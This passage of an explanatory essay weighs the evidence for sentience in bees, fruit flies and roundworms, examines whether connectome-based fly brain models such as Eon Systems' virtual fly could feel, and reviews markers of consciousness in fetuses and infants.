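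*Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) provided the evidence that bees meet a fifth criterion. The researchers touched one of each bee's antennae with a soldering iron, either unheated or at 65 °C. In the next two minutes, bees touched with the hot iron groomed that antenna for an average of 6.7 seconds and the other for 0.8 seconds. Bees touched with the unheated iron groomed the two antennae for 1.2 and 0.6 seconds. But over the full 25 minutes, the heat made no difference to how much the bees groomed.

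The third study concerns pleasure. In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Hiruni Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues gave 45 bees a clear path to their food, with small wooden balls on either side. The bees left the path to roll the balls, though they got no reward for it, and individual bees did so between 1 and 117 times. In a second experiment, 42 other bees could enter two coloured chambers, only one of which held balls. Once the balls were removed, the bees preferred the colour of the chamber that had held them.

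Young bees rolled the balls more than old ones did, just as young mammals play more than old ones. This is hard to explain unless ball rolling was rewarding, but "rewarding" may mean only that the bees' brains reinforced the behaviour. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* raises a similar doubt about experiments in which bees that had just received unexpected sugar were quicker to approach an ambiguous colour. A simple rise in appetite would explain this behaviour, which people have called optimistic.

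### What the fly experiments have found

Fear in humans outlasts its cause. *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus* (2015), by William Gibson, David Anderson and colleagues, looked for something similar in flies. They repeatedly passed a dark paddle over an enclosed arena, casting a shadow on the flies inside. More passes made the flies run faster and hop more, and some froze. Hungry flies left their food and stayed away for a while after the shadow had gone, and they stayed away longer after more passes.

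The researchers could model this with a leaky integrator, which works like a bucket with a hole in it. Each shadow adds to an internal level, x, which then drains away:

x(t) = x₀ × e^(−t/τ)

Here x₀ is the level just after the last shadow, t is the time since then, and τ sets how slowly the level falls. Suppose the level halves every ten seconds and a fly returns to its food when the level reaches 1. The fly will return after twenty seconds if the shadows raised the level to 4, and after thirty seconds if they raised it to 8.

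So a single slowly falling number can reproduce behaviour that looks a lot like fear. That doesn't show that the fly feels nothing, since a simple equation might also describe how a frightened person calms down. But even a simple circuit can have a persistent state without feeling anything. Gibson says in Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?* that the work can't settle whether flies have feelings.

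A more recent preprint, *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* (Jones, Sustar and colleagues, 2025), traced the neural pathways behind escape and avoidance in adult fruit flies. The researchers made different kinds of sensory neuron respond to red light, then lit two quarters of an arena with it. Only one kind, about thirty neurons on the abdomen, made flies both flee immediately and keep avoiding the lit areas for at least 30 seconds after the light went off. A 40 °C probe activated these neurons, while a room-temperature probe did not do so consistently.

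These neurons send 49 per cent of their output connections to cells that carry signals up to the brain, while touch and limb-position neurons send under 30 per cent. The researchers then switched on three groups of these ascending cells separately. One group made flies run and jump but not avoid the place afterwards, while another made them keep avoiding the place without extra jumping. Escaping and staying away therefore depend on partly separate pathways in flies. If flies feel pain, the pathway for staying away is the more promising place to look for it.

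When the same team stimulated headless flies, the flies never walked in a coordinated way, but they kicked and groomed the abdomen where the stimulus was. This weakens the evidence from the bees' fifth criterion. Gibbons and colleagues had suggested that an animal probably needs its brain to direct grooming to an exact spot, but the headless flies groomed roughly the right place without one. Signals from a bee's antenna go straight to its brain, so the brain must be involved when a bee grooms its antenna, but it could be producing the same kind of reflex.

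Some evidence from headless flies points the other way. Hungry flies are less likely than well-fed ones to jump away from extreme heat. According to the Chittka Lab, headless flies still jump, but hunger doesn't make them less likely to. So the brain adjusts the response to what the animal needs, much as a hungry person may put up with a burnt tongue.

In *A positive feedback loop between sensory and octopaminergic neurons underlies nociceptive plasticity*, Boivin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied fly larvae, which roll sideways to escape harm. Repeatedly activating the larvae's nociceptors, the sensory neurons that detect harm, made later rolling more likely and more vigorous, much as sunburn makes a light slap hurt. But part of the change occurred in the sensory neurons, before any signal reached the brain, so becoming more sensitive after harm is only weak evidence of feeling.

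Flies may also play. In *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025) gave flies access to a small spinning carousel. Some avoided it, but others returned repeatedly and stayed for long rides. The glass dome was too low for them to fly aboard. Leipzig University (2025) reports that the researchers could distinguish flies that walked on deliberately from those that jumped on in an uncoordinated way. The flies that kept returning rarely got on by accident. A reflex shared by the whole species would not lead some flies to seek out the carousel and others to avoid it.

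### Barron and Klein's argument from the midbrain

All this evidence is about behaviour and wiring, and someone still has to say why either should go with feeling. In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), Andrew Barron and Colin Klein start from a theory instead:

1. In vertebrates, the midbrain and nearby structures are enough for basic experience, as the neuroscientist Björn Merker had argued.
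2. They are enough because they combine the senses and the body's needs into one model of the moving animal in its surroundings, and use it to decide what to do next.
3. Structures in the insect brain do the same job.
4. So insects probably have basic experience too.

*The search for invertebrate consciousness* explains the parallel in the third step by comparing the superior colliculus, a part of the vertebrate midbrain, with the central complex, near the middle of the insect brain. Both receive information from several senses, model where the animal is in relation to things around it, and send signals to the motor systems. When a walking fly turns, a patch of activity moves round a ring of cells in its central complex like a compass needle.

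The first step is the most disputed. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that human experience requires the cortex, citing experiments that removed the superior colliculus. If that is right, Barron and Klein's argument fails, but insects might still feel something. Birds also lack a layered cortex like ours, and few people conclude that crows feel nothing.

The second step can also be challenged. A robot vacuum cleaner combines its sensor readings into a map, tracks its own position and uses both to steer. Barron and Klein could reply that it has no bodily needs, but many robot vacuums return to the charger when the battery runs low. Barron and Klein need to say how rich an internal model must be before experience begins, and nobody knows how to do that without guessing.

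Even if the whole argument works, it supports phenomenal consciousness and not sentience. A fly could experience its surroundings from a point of view without minding anything that happened there. But flies keep avoiding places where something activated their heat sensors, which is at least some evidence that some things matter to them. This evidence and the evidence for consciousness are more convincing together than either is alone.

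### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long. Most are hermaphrodites, which have exactly 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between these neurons in 1986. The worm pulls back from harmful heat and chemicals, and learns to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill.

The worm also makes trade-offs. Yoichi Shinkai and colleagues (2011) placed a barrier of copper, which worms avoid, between the worms and an attractive smell. Whether a worm crossed depended on how strong the copper and the smell were, and one pair of neurons, called AIA, helped regulate the choice. If so few cells can help weigh a threat against a reward, a trade-off by itself can't be strong evidence of feeling. Gibbons and colleagues designed the hot-feeder experiment so that the bees would rely on what they had learned, rather than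 on what they could sense at that moment, as the worms did.

Barron and Klein don't think worms feel anything. Hungry worms move about more and disperse, but there is no sign that they head for places where they once found food, as hungry ants and bees do. In Barron and Klein's view, a worm reacts to what touches it and has no model of a world with itself in it.

Applying the eight criteria leads to a similar conclusion. In the discussion of a summary of the insect review by Barrett, Chittka and colleagues, Meghan Barrett notes that, according to the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, *C. elegans* fails the criterion of integrative brain regions. Because the map of its nervous system is complete, Barrett treats this as evidence that the worm lacks such regions, not as a gap in the research. That conclusion depends on what counts as a region, because the worm's AIA neurons plainly combine some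 signals. Still, the worm differs from the adult insects covered by the review, all of which met this criterion with very high confidence.

A bee seems much more likely than a worm to feel anything. Biologists have had a map of the worm's nervous system for forty years, but they still can't tell from it whether the worm feels anything.

### What it would mean for an insect to be less sentient

An insect could be less sentient than a human by having fewer kinds of feeling, though this wouldn't make the feelings it does have any weaker. Jones and colleagues found that the fly's abdominal nociceptors responded to heat but not when the researchers stretched, squashed or punctured the abdomen. Other cells might detect such damage, but a fly could conceivably feel burns and not stab wounds. It almost certainly doesn't feel embarrassment or fear old age.

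An insect's experience could also be less unified than ours. When you burn your tongue on soup, the taste, the heat and the annoyance seem to belong to one experience. Much of an insect's movement depends on clusters of neurons along its body, and if any feeling occurred in them, it might not combine with what the brain felt. The bees' choices suggest that information about heat and sugar is combined somewhere. Less unity wouldn't make pain milder, because two separate pains can each be severe.

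Coarser perception is the easiest difference to establish. A fruit fly's eye has fewer than 800 facets, so it sees a room as a blur, although many flies can follow flicker that looks like steady light to us. Blurred vision has little to do with how bad anything feels, just as taking off your glasses doesn't ease a toothache.

The remaining possibility is that insects feel things more weakly, which is often what people mean when they say that insects matter less. A fly has very few neurons, but that doesn't show that its pain is faint. More neurons don't necessarily produce more experience, because most of a large brain's extra neurons do other things. They control bigger bodies, distinguish more faces and store more memories, and those in the cerebellum seem to add little experience.

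A small brain might distinguish fewer levels of pain, but its worst pain could still be as bad as a human's. Similarly, someone who could rate pain only as "none", "some" or "terrible" might suffer as much as someone with a hundred-point scale. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that less intelligent animals might need stronger pain, because they are worse at working out what to avoid. Both this and the opposite view are speculative, because nobody can compare the intensity of a fly's pain with a human's. We couldn't infer it from neuron counts without a theory of what makes pain intense.

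A small brain is a better reason to doubt that an animal feels anything than to think its feelings are mild. If experience requires a global workspace, for example, or the ability to monitor one's own states, it may take a minimum amount of machinery, and a worm could easily have less. As in Kate Bainbridge's case, though, a low probability of pain doesn't mean that any pain would be mild.

### What philosophers and scientists believe

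The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers which groups include some conscious members. About 89 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards including cats, and 65 per cent fish. The figure was 39 per cent for future AI systems, 35 per cent for flies, 24 per cent for worms and 7 per cent for plants. The question was about consciousness rather than sentience, and the survey predates the 2022 review and most of the experiments described here.

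In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. According to the declaration, there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, "including, at minimum, cephalopod molluscs, decapod crustaceans and insects" (quoted in *Phenomenal interface theory*). The declaration also calls it irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

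The second claim is weaker than it sounds in headlines. A philosopher who thinks flies are probably not conscious could still sign the declaration, because a one-in-five chance is a realistic possibility. *Phenomenal interface theory* objects that gathering behavioural markers will always leave people dissatisfied without an account of how and why insects would be conscious. That is true, but an agreed theory could take a very long time, and people kill trillions of insects in the meantime. The declaration doesn't name roundworms, but the words "at minimum" mean it doesn't rule them out.

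## Computer models built from the brains of killed flies

Biologists have already done to fruit flies much of what the engineers would do to the dying woman. They killed the flies, cut their brains into thin slices, imaged every slice and mapped the connections between neurons. A team then turned one of these maps into a connectome model, a program that runs on an ordinary computer. The model is far less than an emulation, but it is the nearest thing anyone has built to a mind copied from a destroyed brain.

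An earlier attempt used the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Since 2011, volunteers in the OpenWorm project have been trying to build a complete digital worm. In 2014 one of them connected a simplified version of the worm's wiring to a Lego robot, which rolled about and backed away from obstacles. Some news reports said that a worm's mind was now in a robot. Models of the worm can now reproduce particular behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but nobody has one that does everything a worm does.

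### How a fly becomes a map

A fly's brain goes through the same slicing, imaging, tracing and correction as the woman's would. Technicians first stain it with heavy metals, which make the cell membranes look dark under an electron microscope. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that correcting the first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years.

That map is called FlyWire, and Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues described it in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). It records the brain of a single seven-day-old female. Sources give different numbers of neurons because the map improved over time. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* lists 127,978 in an earlier version, which lacked many of the light sensors in the eyes, and 139,255 in a later one. For each pair of neurons, the map gives the number of synapses from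 one to the other. It includes more than 50 million synapses.

*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced the finished map of a male fly, which has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The map took a decade to make and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) gave a preliminary account of it. The male map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, whereas FlyWire covers only the brain. This matters for pain, because a model built from FlyWire alone leaves out the abdominal neurons that make living flies flee from heat and then stay away, which connect to other cells in the nerve cord.

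These maps do capture some differences between individuals. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares FlyWire with a map of part of another fly's brain. Strong connections were largely the same in both, but the number of synapses varied a lot. The FlyWire fly had almost twice as many of the most common type of cell in the mushroom body, a region that flies need for learning and memory. Nobody can yet tell from such differences what either fly had learned.

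### How the model works

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned FlyWire into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Each one is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which works much like the leaky bucket that can model a fly's reaction to shadows. Signals from other neurons fill the bucket, it slowly drains, and the neuron fires if the level gets high enough. Two equations describe this:

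dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) ÷ T

dg/dt = −g ÷ τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving. The voltage drifts towards V_rest + g at a rate set by T, which is 20 milliseconds. The input fades at a rate set by τ, which is 5 milliseconds.

The model then runs as follows:

1. When a neuron fires, the signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the neurons it connects to.
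2. The input g of each receiving neuron jumps by the number of synapses between the two × 0.275 millivolts. The jump is upwards if the sending neuron excites others and downwards if it inhibits them.
3. If the receiving neuron's voltage reaches −45 millivolts, it fires too.
4. Its voltage returns to −52 millivolts and can't change for the next 2.2 milliseconds.

For example, suppose a neuron is at rest and one pulse arrives from a single neighbour. The equations give a peak in voltage about nine milliseconds later, at roughly 16 per cent of the jump in g. The neighbour would need about 160 synapses onto the neuron to raise its voltage by the 7 millivolts required for firing. With fewer, the neuron fires only if other pulses arrive at around the same time.

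Every neuron in the model has the same resting voltage, threshold, delay and rate of draining, although all of these vary among real neurons. The model's neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Shiu and colleagues took nearly all the settings from earlier work on flies and fitted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the tube through which a fly feeds.

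The map doesn't show directly whether a neuron excites or inhibits others, so the team used software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases. They treated GABA and glutamate as inhibitory and everything else, including dopamine and serotonin, as excitatory. About a quarter of the neurons release glutamate, which can have either effect in flies. When the team assumed instead that glutamate excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. Any resemblance between the model's response and a dislike of bitter tastes therefore depends on an educated guess about glutamate's effect.

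### What the 95 per cent refers to

Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu now works, has used this model to promote its own model. Human Progress reprinted a passage from the newsletter of Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross stating that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Readers could easily take this to mean that the model does what a fly would do 95 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent figure probably comes from one experiment. Shiu and colleagues bred flies in which red light switched on a chosen type of neuron, and tested 106 types to see which made the fly lift its proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would do this, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But 92 of the types did nothing, so someone who answered "no" every time would have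 scored 87 per cent.

Shiu and colleagues themselves report that 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could check were correct, or 84 per cent without the experiment on the 106 types. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg 2026) restated the first figure as "91% behavior accuracy". Almost all the predictions were about which neurons respond to tastes or to touches on the antennae, and which ones make a fly extend its proboscis or groom. None were about a fly deciding where to go, remembering a bad experience or protecting an injury.

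Even so, the model did much better than many neuroscientists would have expected from wiring alone. The sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the team randomly shuffled them. The model also predicted that one group of taste neurons reduces feeding, which nobody had known. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to mild salt. When the researchers switched them on in living flies, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water.

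Some of the model's failures probably come from its simplifications. A neuron type called Usnea matters for feeding in real flies but hardly at all in the model. It probably works by releasing neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Another type, Phantom, makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by silencing a neuron that was holding the movement back. This can't happen in the model, because every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so Phantom has no activity to silence.

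All these experiments also used different flies from the one whose brain was mapped, so the results show that the model captures something flies have in common. No one can check whether the model would behave like that fly, because she is dead and nobody recorded her behavior.

### Eon's fly with a body

In March 2026 Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. A cloud of neurons flickers beside it. *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation* (Nemitz, 2026) quotes the claim that the fly was "not an animated model or an agent based on reinforcement learning". Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

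Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the virtual fly worked. Eon had joined Shiu's model to NeuroMechFly, other researchers' simulated fly body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model, and activity spreads through the wiring. The program then checks a few neurons that, in a real fly, carry commands to the body. One sets the forward speed, two steer, others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.

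The wiring therefore helps determine what the simulated fly does, but controllers in the body model move its legs. Researchers had already trained those controllers to imitate real flies. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a living fly about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this work, and Eon simulated none of them. A three-line script could replace the whole brain model without changing the video much: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk.

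A map of another female fly's brain and nerve cord suggests that this gap is large. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neurons that move a body part get their strongest input from sensors in that part, and the central brain influences them only weakly. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, says these local loops probably drive most actions. Eon uses trained controllers in place of those loops.

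The glowing neurons are even less relevant to what the fly does. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that they come from a separate model of the visual system, which its builders trained on a task and which doesn't copy any particular fly. Eon feeds their activity into the brain model but concedes that it is currently "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour.

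In the same post, Eon also conceded that its staff had chosen by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. It warned against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Eon would have had few critics if it had announced only what this post describes. Andregg later told The Verge, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept", and described several levels of it. But on that view, Shiu's model would already have been a partial upload in 2024, as would many other models that use some real wiring.

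The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Academic researchers replied two weeks after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached the roundworm's neural wiring to a simulated fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The fly walked very realistically.

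A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain anything specific to walking on six legs. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a trained network can produce lifelike movement from a completely wrong brain model, and they call their own creation biologically meaningless.

The journal *eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 together with its reviewers' comments. The editors and reviewers called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but wanted more analysis and a clearer account of the methods. One reviewer agreed that the researchers were right to challenge Eon, but thought the paper had rigour problems of its own. The paper claims that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's wiring, but the researchers hadn't tried one. Two reviewers noted that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm in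 the worm's wiring.

One of these two also asked how the team would have known the model was bad if they had used a fly's brain instead. They would have had to compare the activity inside the model with recordings from living flies, because realistic walking wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The paper also isn't a direct test of Eon's system. Eon chose its command neurons because experiments had linked them to turning, walking or feeding, whereas the worm's neurons had no connection to the fly's leg movements. Still, both cases show that a virtual fly's graceful walk isn't evidence that its brain model works. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies convincingly, controlled by a network trained only on real flies' movements.

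### Flies that play video games

After the male map came out, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most of the ones he could check didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement.

The person who made the Beat Saber video said that the system had learned only one track, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw, so it had more or less memorised one set of moves. Other projects add a flexible trained network on top of the wiring, and this network can learn the game by itself, as the digital sphinx's network learned to walk. Others adjust the connection strengths through training, so the real fly's synapse counts are only a starting point and the finished system may work quite differently from a fly.

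The games give little reason to share one Reddit user's worry that people were torturing the virtual flies. In a typical training procedure, a low score changes some numbers in the program, and it need not activate the counterparts of the neurons that detect heat or injury. Stimulating those neurons directly would be more likely to hurt a virtual fly, but it would still be unclear whether the model reproduces enough of a fly to feel pain.

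### What each theory would find missing

The fly models omit learning, neuromodulators, internal states and continuous activity, all of which might matter for feeling. Theories of consciousness differ on which of these omissions would rule out feeling, and some imply that the main obstacle is something else.

| Theory | Most serious problem with the model | Could better software fix it? |
|---|---|---|
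| Computational functionalism | It lacks neuromodulators and internal states | Yes |
| Global workspace theory | Nobody has shown that it broadcasts anything widely | Yes |
| Midbrain view, as Barron and Klein apply it to insects | Nobody has shown that it tracks its own body in its surroundings | Yes |
| Integrated information theory | The computer's physical wiring is nothing like the fly's | No, although different hardware might |
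| Biological naturalism | It isn't alive | No |

Learning is probably the least serious omission. The connections in Shiu's model never change, but a living fly doesn't learn much in one second either, and people who can't form new memories still feel pain.

For a functionalist, the missing chemistry is much more worrying. A hungry fly tolerates more heat than a well-fed one, but the model can't be hungry. Dopamine and serotonin often act slowly in a living brain, but in the model they have the same brief effect as any other excitatory signal. If their slow effects are part of what makes an experience good or bad, the model might lack sentience even if it had some bare experience.

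A workspace theorist would look for a signal that spreads widely and stays available. When Shiu and colleagues made the sugar neurons fire 200 times a second, 455 neurons responded, about 0.4 per cent of the total. The signal could still have reached several specialised processes, since a few hundred neurons can do a lot in a fly. But the team ran each simulation for only one second. Living flies stay away from a place for at least half a minute after researchers stop activating their heat-sensitive neurons there, and a one-second run couldn't show an effect that lasts that long.

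Barron and Klein's argument that insects have experiences depends on the brain structures that keep track of where the animal is, so they would want to see the brain's compass working. Shiu and colleagues note that a similar model of the compass circuit has reproduced its function. This makes it plausible that wiring and simple neurons can produce a compass, but it doesn't show that Eon's fly has one. Eon's fly also steers by taste and hardly uses its simulated eyes.

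Supporters of integrated information theory would be least concerned that the model's neurons are silent between stimuli. On their theory, a neuron that isn't firing can still contribute to experience, as long as it could have fired and made a difference. They would say that the ordinary processor rules out experience, and that adding dopamine to the software wouldn't change that. A biological naturalist would give a similar answer, but because nothing happens to Eon's fly if it never eats, even though it walks towards food.

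### Certainly not conscious, or nobody knows?

Mineault says that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". Andregg disagrees. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We don't know what its experience is - nobody does." He adds that Eon takes seriously the possibility that the virtual fly is conscious.

Andregg made this remark just after calling the program a real uploaded animal, a description that Eon's own technical post gives strong reasons to reject. A company that sells the idea of brain emulation also benefits if people wonder whether its product feels. But someone can reject the upload claim and still agree that nobody knows whether the program feels. No minimum for feeling has been accepted, and the program preserves a real animal's wiring in more detail than anything before it.

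Mineault's explanation of the demonstrations shows that we shouldn't treat what the virtual flies do as evidence of feeling. That removes the most tempting reason to think they feel anything, but it doesn't prove that they don't. He is still much closer to the truth than anyone who says an animal has been uploaded. The model is best at predicting how flies extend the proboscis and clean their antennae, and simple reflexes might explain both, since even headless flies can groom. Nobody has shown in the model the behaviour that makes scientists suspect living flies feel something, such as avoiding a place long after the harm has stopped.

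### Multiplying three chances

We can make "very unlikely" more precise by splitting the question into three parts:

P(the model feels) = P(flies feel) × P(the material doesn't matter) × P(the model keeps what matters)

Each probability assumes that the answer to every earlier part was yes. The formula ignores the implausible possibility that the model feels something even though living flies don't. The numbers below are only illustrations, and nobody has measured any of them.

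| | Flies feel | The material doesn't matter | The model keeps what matters | The model feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 10% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 1% | 0.15%, or about 1 in 670 |
| Generous | 60% | 80% | 10% | 4.8%, or about 1 in 21 |

The sceptical and generous results differ by a factor of 2,400. Most of that comes from the last of the three chances, where the sceptic and the optimist differ by a factor of 100 on how much of the fly the model has kept. They differ by a factor of only six on whether flies feel and four on whether the material matters, although people argue far more about those two questions.

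That is also the number most likely to change. Suppose researchers added the nerve cord, the neuromodulators and hunger, and showed that activity inside the model matched recordings from living flies. Someone who started with the middle row might raise that number from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Their estimate of the chance that the model feels would rise from 0.15 per cent to 7.5 per cent, even though they hadn't changed their mind about flies or silicon.

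Running more copies of today's model has no such effect. If a million computers run the same program with the same inputs, the chance that any of them feels something is still 0.15 per cent on the middle estimate, because almost certainly either all of them feel something or none do. Multiplying that chance by the number of copies would wrongly suggest that about 1,500 of them feel something and the rest don't.

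## The human brain before and after birth

A person begins as a single cell, which feels nothing, and starts to feel at some point before the age of two. The developing brain is human and alive throughout, and we know that living human brains can feel, whereas it is uncertain whether a virtual fly can. It is still unclear how much of a brain has to be working before it feels anything, and whether feeling begins at a particular moment.

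### From the first neurons to the first birthday

Doctors count the weeks of pregnancy from the mother's last period, about two weeks before conception, so birth comes around week 40. The ages in the table are approximate.

| Age | What happens | Who might say that experience begins here |
|---|---|---|
| Week 6 | The first neurons form | None of the main theories |
| Weeks 7–8 | The embryo turns its head by reflex when something touches it near the mouth | None of the main theories |
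| Weeks 12–16 | Fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate, a temporary layer under the cortex | Some people who think feeling doesn't need a mature cortex |
| Weeks 24–26 | The fibres form synapses in the cortex, where electrical activity comes in bursts | People who think experience needs the thalamus and cortex together |
| Weeks 30–36 | Electrical activity becomes more continuous, and the brain responds to voices and sound patterns | The same people, if they also require organised activity |
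| Birth to 5 months | Networks linking the front and back of the cortex develop, and babies begin to direct their own attention | Workspace theorists |
| After 12 months | Children begin to recognise themselves and think about their own minds | Supporters of higher-order theories |

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the person has a thought about it. In an example from Scientific American, you see a red apple and think, "I see a red apple." If experience requires such thoughts, babies may not have experiences. At the other extreme, *When does consciousness arise?*, published in 2026, traces consciousness to feelings such as hunger and pain, which it attributes mainly to the upper brainstem. On that view, a fetus could feel something before its cortex is connected, though it is hard to say in which week.

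Integrated information theory gives no date either, because nobody can calculate phi for a fetal brain. But even a small loop of neurons can have phi above zero, so a supporter of the theory could expect faint experience very early. Biological naturalism barely narrows the range, since the embryo is alive from the start.

Many researchers think consciousness could plausibly begin only once the thalamus and cortex are connected. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* dates these connections to about week 25. *Evidences of emerging pain consciousness during prenatal development*, a review that found only eight relevant papers, concludes from this anatomy that consciousness is unlikely before week 24. That conclusion assumes that experience needs the cortex, which defenders of the midbrain view deny.

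After week 24, doctors can record the brain activity of babies born very early. At first, bursts of activity alternate with silences that can last many seconds. The silences shorten over the following weeks, and distinct sleep states appear.

In the last trimester the fetal brain also responds to the outside world. *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing*, a review on pregnant livestock, describes human brain scans in which part of the cortex responded more to voices than to pure tones at week 33. At week 34, fetuses responded differently to their mother's voice than to a stranger's. They must have learned something about her voice, but as *Preparing for Life After Birth* points out, fetal learning doesn't require conscious processing.

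### Hearing a broken pattern

Researchers would like a test that separates conscious hearing from mere reaction. The best-known candidate is the local-global test, which researchers have also adapted for brain tissue grown in the laboratory. *Validating electrical stimulation through the somatosensory system* describes the usual design. Each trial has five sounds. The first four are the same, and the fifth either matches them (AAAAA) or differs (AAAAB). The fifth sound differs in 80 per cent of trials in one block and 20 per cent in another.

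Someone who has heard the sound sequence AAAAB many times comes to expect the B. If AAAAA then plays, it breaks the overall pattern, even though all five of its sounds are the same. To detect the break, the brain has to learn the whole sequence and retain it from one trial to the next.

When the fifth sound merely differs from the fourth, the brain produces a quick response, which can occur in sleep or coma. When a sequence breaks the overall pattern, adults produce a later response called the P300, which typically begins about 300 milliseconds after the sound. Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2009, found this later response only in adults who were paying attention and had noticed the pattern.

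In 2020, Julia Moser and colleagues gave a version of the test to 20 newborns, measuring the magnetic fields their brains produced. The newborns showed a late response to the broken pattern, but only when they were in an active state. In 2021, the team tested 56 fetuses between weeks 25 and 40, using sensors placed around the mothers' abdomens. The fetuses showed a late response reliably only from about week 35.

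Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, call such results perhaps the most direct evidence that consciousness is present soon after birth, though they consider this evidence preliminary. They also report an objection to the fetal result from the neuroscientist Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz. The fetuses responded when a sequence broke the overall pattern, but not when one sound differed from those before it, so they may have heard each familiar sequence as a single sound. Noticing a rare sequence would then require only the simple kind of detection that can happen without consciousness.

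The results are clearer for three-month-olds. *The origins of time* describes a study in which they responded to both kinds of change, using partly separate brain systems. This makes it much less likely that they were hearing each sequence as a single unit.

Sleep makes the test harder to interpret. *Cross-paradigm fNIRS brain activity in 1-month-old infants* reports a simpler listening experiment from 2026 with 181 babies in rural Gambia and 58 in Cambridge, all naturally asleep. Their brains responded less as a sound repeated, and did not respond more strongly again when the sound changed. Because the babies were asleep, this result is little evidence either way about whether they are conscious when awake.

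A late response may not prove consciousness even in adults. In 2015 Athina Tzovara and colleagues reported that the brains of some comatose patients could distinguish the rare sequences from the common ones. Other researchers disputed the analysis. If the result is right, a fetus could pass the test without experiencing the sounds.

### Faces that babies may or may not see

Sid Kouider and colleagues used pictures instead in *A Neural Marker of Perceptual Consciousness in Infants* (2013). They showed faces very briefly to 80 infants aged 5, 12 or 15 months, with other images before and after each face that made it hard to see. Adults don't see a face that is shown too briefly, but suddenly start to report it once its duration passes a threshold. Their late brain response also rises sharply at this threshold, while earlier responses grow more steadily.

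The infants' brains showed a late response with the same kind of threshold. It began after about 750 milliseconds in the older infants. In the five-month-olds it was weaker and began after about 900 milliseconds. The comparable adult response begins after about 300 milliseconds. If this response marks when a person becomes conscious of a face, five-month-olds see the face about 0.6 seconds later than adults.

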